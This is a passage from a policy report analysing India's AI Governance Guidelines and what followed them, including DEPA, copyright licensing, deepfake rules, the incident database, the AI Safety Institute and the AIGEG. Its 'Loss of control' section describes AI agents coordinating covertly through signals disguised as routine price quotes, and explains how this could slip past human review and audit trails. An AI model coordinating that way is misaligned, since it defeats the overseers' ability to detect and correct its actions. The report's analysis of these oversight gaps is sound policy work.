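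The committee referred these questions to the proposed AI Governance Group without answering them, and said some might require legislation. It raised the possibility of a right to data portability, which would let people move their data between services. But it also named data protection, along with copyright, as an area where amendments could "encourage innovation", which sounds more like a plan to loosen the data protection act for developers than to strengthen it.

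### The techno-legal approach and DEPA

The committee gave the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) as its example of the techno-legal approach, in which a system's design enforces a legal requirement. Indian financial companies already use DEPA to share data when their customers give permission.

DEPA works through consent tokens, which are electronic records of what data a recipient may have, for what purpose and for how long. Suppose a small business applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of its bank statements. The business approves the request through a consent manager, which issues a token. The business's bank checks the token and sends only those statements. If the token has expired or the business has revoked it, the bank sends nothing. The system thus enforces the legal requirement of consent for a specific purpose.

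"DEPA for AI Training" adapts this idea to model development, where a developer may need millions of records but does not need to read them. Its 2023 design documents describe electronic contracts that specify the datasets, permitted uses, duration and terms of revocation, according to Makhana Mornings' *MeitY launches handbook for controlled AI training* (2026). The data enter a secure computing environment in encrypted form for training, and further conditions govern which results may leave.

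*India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) lists differential privacy as another part of the design. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. In its standard form, the developer adds enough random noise to the computation that, for any two datasets differing only in one person's record, the probability of any result differs by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

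The committee acknowledged that privacy technology can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that DEPA has a limited role once a model is trained. A lending model can treat applicants unfairly even if nobody's data leaked during its training, so the committee also wanted bias audits, transparency frameworks and sectoral rules. DEPA also cannot improve poor data. The Centre for Internet & Society surveyed medical professionals, hospitals and technology companies, and found that many considered the quality of Indian health datasets a problem.

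MeitY launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training in Bengaluru on 31 October 2026, with support from iSPIRT, the technology think tank whose co-founder Sharad Sharma sat on both of Ravindran's committees. The government plans pilots in finance and healthcare, and the draft framework projects a potential $500 billion in AI-driven value for the economy by 2030. Makhana Mornings noted that the public version of the software was unfinished and not intended for production use. The committee had written that techno-legal measures tend to work best when someone has already tested them, and by that standard DEPA for AI Training was not ready for wide use a year after the Guidelines.

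### Copyright in training data

Indian copyright law allows "fair dealing" with a work for private or personal use, including research. The committee read this exception as excluding commercial use and research by institutions, and concluded that it might not cover many kinds of AI training. The Centre for Internet & Society had disputed the draft report's similar reading. It argued that training does not use a work for its expression, so it was premature to presume infringement.

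The committee leaned towards a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works to analyse them by computer. It suggested a "balanced approach" that would allow such mining while protecting copyright holders, but did not say how. It left the detailed recommendations to a separate committee formed in April 2025 by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright.

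That committee rejected the exception in a working paper on 8 December 2025, a month after MeitY released the Guidelines. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, it proposed giving developers the right to train on any work they had accessed lawfully, in return for royalties set under the law. Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training* describes this as the view of a majority of the eight-member committee. BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training* reported that the committee thought a broad mining exception would undermine copyright and leave smaller creators with little control or pay. Companies would owe royalties only after launching a product commercially.

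If a company wanted to train a model on a Tamil novelist's books, a mining exception would let it do so without paying her, although some countries let authors opt out. Voluntary licensing would let her refuse or bargain over the price. The DPIIT committee's plan would not let her refuse, but it would entitle her to a share of the royalties if the company sold its model.

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, warned in its response, *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), that royalties might never reach creators. It cited a labour welfare fund that had collected Rs 5,200 crore without paying it out. It also objected to a single body setting the price, which it thought a market would do better, and expected the paperwork to deter many genuine creators from taking part.

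The DPIIT committee had promised a second paper within two months, on whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated works. By October 2026 it had not prepared one, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Delhi High Court issued an interim order in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (2026) describes the order as the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material is infringement, and calls it a narrow escape for OpenAI. An opinion article in Hindustan Times, *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), warned developers not to misread the order as permission to ignore copyright. The final judgment was still pending in August, and without it or the second paper, developers had neither the exception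 that MeitY's committee favoured nor the licence that DPIIT's committee proposed.

### Deepfakes and labelling

The drafting committee discussed two ways to establish where content comes from. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark showing that an AI system made or altered something. A provenance record, such as the one defined by the industry standard C2PA, accompanies a file and documents its origin and later edits. The committee admitted that malicious users can bypass these tools and that tracing content can threaten people's privacy. It proposed an expert committee to develop global standards and test them rigorously, and it wanted the AI Governance Group to consider whether further legal measures were needed.

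It also wanted the standards to focus on "certifying information as genuine". This partly avoids the problem that forgers will not label their forgeries. A news agency could attach a verifiable record to its photographs, and readers could then distrust a supposed agency photograph that lacked one. But people may also come to distrust genuine footage from a bystander whose phone does not create such records.

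MeitY did not wait for these standards. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before it released the Guidelines, it proposed binding rules on synthetic content as an amendment to the IT Rules, which set the due-diligence duties of intermediaries. It issued the final version in February 2026, with several changes:

| Subject | Draft of October 2025 | Final rules of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information that a computer creates or alters so that it appears authentic | Audio and visual content only, with exceptions for routine editing |
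| Label | At least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip | Prominent, but with no fixed size |
| Large social media platforms | Must ask users to declare synthetic content and check their answers | Kept |
| Removal after an official order | No change to the existing limit of 36 hours | Three hours |

The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) explains that the three-hour limit applies to AI-generated content that a court or competent authority has flagged. A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its immunity under section 79. That threat is serious for a social network, which depends on the immunity for everything its users post, but weaker for the provider of an image generator, which probably never had immunity for the images under the drafting committee's reading of the law.

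The rules partly fit the Guidelines. They address a specific harm without requiring licences for models, and the committee had called for immediate action on deepfakes. MeitY also dropped the fixed label size, the most burdensome part of its draft. But the committee had wanted experts to test the standards first and had advised regulators to choose the least burdensome instrument that would work. Labels mostly affect people who follow the rules, since a blackmailer can run an open model on a private computer and leave the label off. The three-hour limit is more useful against blackmailers because it applies to the platform that carries the video. But this limit, the strictest of the new rules, leaves the platform almost no time to challenge a mistaken order, so it relies heavily on officials and courts to identify unlawful content correctly.

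## Risk monitoring, the AI Safety Institute and the coordinating bodies

Deepfakes, the subject of MeitY's first binding rules on AI, belong to only one of the six categories of risk in the Guidelines. The drafting committee based the categories on existing literature and gave examples of each:

| Category | The committee's examples |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, inputs that trick AI systems in critical infrastructure |
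| Bias and discrimination | An employment decision based on inaccurate data |
| Transparency failures | Developing a system with personal data without the person's consent |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of the AI value chain by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation |
| Loss of control | AI systems that disrupt public order and safety |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons |

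The categories overlap, since a faked video of a general announcing a retreat would be both malicious use and a threat to national security. The third category is also oddly named, because using people's data without consent is wrong even when a company is transparent about it. The list is a reasonable checklist, but the committee did not rank the categories or say how likely or severe each risk was. It left that to a risk classification designed for India and based on evidence of actual harm.

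A local classification makes sense for bias, because an Indian surname often indicates caste and a fairness test designed in California would probably not check for that. It makes less sense for a model that helps criminals write malware, because malware works the same way everywhere. Relying on evidence of past harm can also miss rare but severe risks, which may leave no record until it is too late to prevent the damage.

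The committee wanted the classification to take account of vulnerable groups, especially children and women. It was concerned about children's exposure to harmful content and to recommendation algorithms that exploit developing brains by putting engagement ahead of well-being. It thought India could lead in building techno-legal protections for children, but it proposed no specific design rule or age limit. It also noted that women suffer most from sexual deepfakes. The February 2026 rules on synthetic content help with deepfakes but do not cover recommendation algorithms.

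### Loss of control

The committee noted that AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with little supervision, were already directing their own actions and working together. It said this might require the government to rethink its approach. It also warned that advanced systems might create "covert protocols" or collaborate in ways that amplify security problems, spread disinformation and cause a "disruptive loss of control".

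MeitY's text lists several safeguards, including human review and audit trails. If an electricity company used an agent to balance supply and demand, human review would require an engineer to approve any instruction that cuts power to a district. An audit trail would record each instruction so that investigators could reconstruct a failure. Where decisions are too fast for a person to check, as in high-speed share trading, the committee suggested circuit breakers and other automatic limits. The electricity company could block any instruction that changes the load by more than a fixed amount.

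These safeguards work better against ordinary errors than against covert coordination. If two agents exchanged signals disguised as routine price quotes, the engineer would see only a series of reasonable instructions. The audit trail would contain the messages but not their hidden meaning. A circuit breaker might limit the damage, but only if someone had already capped the right quantity.

The safeguards also apply mainly once a system is in use. The committee set no capability thresholds, meaning measured levels of ability (such as breaking into a secure network unaided) at which a developer must add protections or delay release. It did not call for mandatory testing before release or propose any duty specific to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It advised regulators to prioritize "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being,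 which makes it harder to argue for acting early on uncertain risks.

These omissions can be defended, since the committee preferred to regulate uses rather than the technology, and many leading developers are based abroad, where Indian regulators have little reach. But a foreign model can affect an Indian bank as soon as a criminal gets access to it, and the bank's regulator cannot make the model safer.

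The Reserve Bank has therefore worked on the banks' defences. In early June 2026 it gave banks and other regulated firms until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their protection against cyber risks from frontier AI. Nadkarni reported that a deputy governor confirmed the central bank had issued advisories and mentioned "Mythos-class models", a reference to Anthropic's Mythos.

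CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, has taken a similar approach. In July the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that AI could automate reconnaissance and speed up attacks on software flaws. According to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), CERT-In had run exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, and the government had issued guidelines to equipment makers on protecting against flaws that AI helps attackers exploit faster. These measures prepare possible victims but place no requirements on AI developers.

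MeitY may be reconsidering. It cited developments in advanced models when it delayed its consultation paper on a law. Hindustan Times linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption.

### The incident database

In January 2025 the subcommittee proposed a database of AI incidents, which a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY would set up and run. The drafting committee kept the database but proposed that sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies could maintain local databases, and that a national system would query them and collect their data. All the databases would use the same set of fields so that reports could be compared. The drafting committee did not say who would run the national system, but it wanted to use CERT-In's existing reporting channels.

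Companies, public bodies and individuals could report to the database voluntarily and without penalty. Analysts would look for patterns in the reports, and policymakers would use the results to revise the risk classification and strengthen oversight. The committee also wanted the database to hold classified intelligence on disinformation and cyberattacks, which would require much tighter access controls than reports of everyday failures.

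Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The tool misses the disease in a patient whose image came from an old portable machine, and she goes untreated for two months. The report might then pass through the system as follows:

1. The hospital reports the error to a health database, describing the tool, the type of machine and the injury.
2. The national system finds similar reports from two hospitals in other states, all involving portable machines.
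3. Analysts conclude that the developer trained the tool mostly on images from newer equipment.
4. The government moves X-ray tools into a higher risk category, and health authorities advise hospitals to test them on their own machines before relying on them.

No single hospital could have found the pattern, which is the best argument for a shared database. But the process depends on the hospital reporting the incident first, and it has little reason to do so, since a report creates a record that the patient's lawyer could use. The committee's recommendation of confidentiality could not stop a court from ordering disclosure. The developer has even less reason to report, since it might lose customers across the country.

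A duty to report would remove some of this difficulty. CERT-In already requires reports of cybersecurity incidents. If a hacker had altered the X-ray tool, the hospital would probably have had to report the attack, but if poor training data had caused the same missed diagnosis, reporting it would have been optional. However, a hospital that fears punishment may write as little as possible in a compulsory report. The government could require reports of serious injuries and keep the no-penalty rule for other incidents, a combination the committee did not consider.

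The Guidelines also give two definitions of an incident. The main text uses the OECD's, under which an AI system must have led to harm. The glossary's definition also covers malfunctions that could "potentially" cause harm. If a radiologist had caught the missed tuberculosis in time, the case would be an incident under the glossary's definition but not the main text's. The broader definition seems better, since near misses are more common than injuries and hospitals lose less by admitting them.

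The patient might not benefit from the report. The committee wanted complaint procedures kept separate from the database, so she would have to complain to the hospital herself.

### The AI Safety Institute

The committee expected the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do much of the technical work. The government had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model, according to a written reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024). In January 2025 Vaishnaw announced the institute as part of the IndiaAI Mission. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser described a hub-and-spoke model in which research institutions and private companies join a central hub and take on projects.

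The Mission had already selected eight projects, on subjects such as machine unlearning, bias and tools for auditing algorithms. The government chose five more from over 400 proposals submitted in response to a second call in December 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. The new projects included work on bias audits and on testing how well systems withstand failure.

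Under the committee's plan, the institute would test AI systems for risks, draft standards and testing methods, and train officials. It would issue guidance on how existing laws apply to AI and represent India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It would also give the coordinating bodies risk assessments and reports on how well industry was complying.

The institute can advise, but the committee gave it no power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company. If its researchers found that a hiring tool rejected qualified women, they could inform MeitY or a regulator, which would have to find a law to act under. The reports on industry compliance would depend on what companies chose to disclose.

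Money is also short. The Mission allocated Rs 20.46 crore to all Safe and Trusted AI work. An equal split among the 13 projects would give each about Rs 1.6 crore and leave nothing for the institute. The committee recommended "adequate resources" without naming a sum. The hub-and-spoke model saves money by using existing laboratories, and it works well for building tools. It is less suited to testing a powerful model before release, which requires a permanent team, secure computers and an agreement with the developer.

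Official accounts differ on how developed the institute is. The Guidelines called it "recently established" in November 2025. Three months later, the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that India "is establishing" it. In March, the government magazine *New India Samachar* (2026) described a network of partners with tools and frameworks still in development. These accounts are compatible if the institute began as a research programme and was gradually becoming an organisation.

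That would also explain why an opinion article of 1 October, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), called for something the government had announced 20 months earlier. The article warned that if India waited, other countries would decide what AI safety means for the developing world. It described safety institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. By that standard, 13 research projects are useful preparation but are not a safety institute.

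### From a coordination committee to the AIGEG

The subcommittee's draft proposed a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee that would meet regularly, issue joint guidance and promote self-regulation. According to the news site Storyboard18, its members would include officials, regulators and experts from industry and universities. The committee would also look for risks in private systems whose developers did not already deal with a regulator. The Technical Secretariat would advise the committee, run the incident database and negotiate voluntary commitments with companies.

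The drafting committee replaced the coordination committee with the AI Governance Group (AIGG), made up of government bodies and regulators, and put the outside experts on a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise it. The TPEC and the AISI took over most of the secretariat's advisory and technical work. Separating officials from experts made it clearer who would decide and who would advise, but the experts lost their seats on the main body.

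MeitY created a different body on 13 April 2026, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists its ten members and terms of reference, which differ from the committee's plan in several ways:

| | AIGG, as proposed in November 2025 | AIGEG, as created in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The Principal Scientific Adviser | The minister for electronics and IT, with the junior minister as vice-chair |
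| Ministries and departments | MeitY, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | MeitY, Economic Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition and data protection, plus others such as the Reserve Bank | None |
| Advisory and security bodies | NITI Aayog, Office of the PSA | NITI Aayog, the PSA, the Chief Economic Adviser, the National Security Council Secretariat |
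| Mandate | Coordinate policy, oversee national initiatives, hold firms accountable, study risks and legal gaps | The same, plus a ten-year plan for deploying AI and preparation for its effects on jobs |

A minister can settle disputes between departments more easily than a scientific adviser can, so the AIGEG may be more effective than the AIGG would have been. But it also gives MeitY more control. Under the committee's plan, someone outside the ministry would have led the main group. Instead, MeitY supplies the AIGEG's chair, vice-chair and convener. The convener, MeitY secretary S. Krishnan, also chairs the TPEC, the panel that advises the group. According to Tech Observer, the panel's experts include industry representatives and professors from IIT Madras and IIT Gandhinagar.

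The absence of regulators matters more, because the group has to coordinate their policies and they would have to enforce most of its decisions. The group can still invite them, but they cannot object as members. The Home Ministry, which deals with AI-enabled crime, is also absent, although the National Security Council Secretariat handles some of the same issues.

The economic tasks came from the government's annual Economic Survey, which had called for an authority to align the use of AI with labour-market conditions. The group must sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to whether the data, skills, laws and capacity to help displaced workers are in place. These criteria measure readiness more than risk, so a welfare database like Telangana's might do well on data and skills and still cut off families entitled to food.

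The terms of reference do not say how often the group should meet. Two weeks after its creation, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that officials expected it to push for a single legal framework for all AI companies operating in India. They also expected it to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. One official spoke of "regulatory sandboxes" that products must not overstep, which seems almost the opposite of the Guidelines' use of sandboxes to relax the rules.

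### Sectoral regulators and standards bodies

The drafting committee wanted sectoral regulators to lead in monitoring harm, issuing guidance and enforcing the law in their own fields. The Reserve Bank's order on frontier AI shows the advantage of this approach. The Reserve Bank already supervised the banks, knew whom to ask and could set a deadline of weeks without waiting for a new statute or authority.

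The telecom regulator, TRAI, published draft guidelines on 30 October 2026. Its work will sometimes overlap with the Reserve Bank's. If a bank used an AI voice assistant to call customers about missed payments, the Reserve Bank would be concerned with how the bank treated borrowers, and TRAI with the calls. Their rules could contradict each other or leave a gap. The committee had planned for both regulators to sit on the AIGG partly to avoid this. Neither regulator sits on the AIGEG, though the Department of Telecommunications does.

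Some uses of AI, such as recruitment software sold to private employers, have no strong regulator comparable to the Reserve Bank. The committee acknowledged that regulators had limited capacity and that no single regulator was responsible for emerging technologies. It made MeitY responsible for AI overall, but the ministry also has to promote AI and may therefore be slow to restrict it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre would play a supporting role by developing standards for classifying risks and for testing and certifying systems. The AISI would contribute drafts. A regulator could then require a hospital or bank to meet one of these standards instead of writing its own technical rules.

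### The February 2026 summit and the action plan

In February 2026, India hosted the first global AI summit in the Global South, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. More than 100 countries took part in seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI. The committee had urged the government to deliver "tangible outcomes" as host. On safety, the government unveiled the New Delhi Frontier Commitments, according to MLex's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier Commitments at AI summit*. India had no AI statute under which a regulator could enforce them, so they fit the committee's preference for voluntary measures.

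The government also used the summit to promote the Guidelines. A Press Information Bureau summary of 15 February presented them as a release at the summit, although MeitY had published them three months earlier. The summary repeated the committee's action plan, which sets no dates for its short-term items. Progress on them by December 2026 was uneven:

| Short-term item | Progress |
|---|---|
| Establish the AIGG | MeitY created the AIGEG instead, in April 2026 |
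| Establish the TPEC | Done in April 2026 |
| Develop a risk classification for India | Still a recommendation in the February summary |
| Review gaps in the law and suggest amendments | New rules on synthetic content in February; consultation paper on an AI law delayed in December |
| Adopt voluntary frameworks | New Delhi Frontier Commitments in February |
| Publish a master circular listing the laws that apply to AI | Still a recommendation in the February summary |
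| Prepare the incident database and complaint procedures | Still a recommendation in the February summary |
| Develop clear rules on liability | Still a recommendation in the February summary |
| Expand access to data and computing power | Datasets on AIKosh rose from 1,500 in August 2025 to more than 9,500 in February; graphics processors stayed at about 38,000, against a target of 100,000 |
| Run public awareness and training programmes | A free introductory AI course and a network of training laboratories |
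| Put safety and privacy tools into use | 13 research projects selected; DEPA handbook launched in October, with the software unfinished |

The government made the clearest progress in setting up committees and supplying data, which it could do by itself. The risk classification and the incident database are harder because they need cooperation from regulators and companies, and because they depend on each other. The committee wanted incident reports to inform the classification, but regulators need some idea of which systems are risky before they can decide which incidents to look for. A provisional classification, revised as reports came in, would have avoided the delay.
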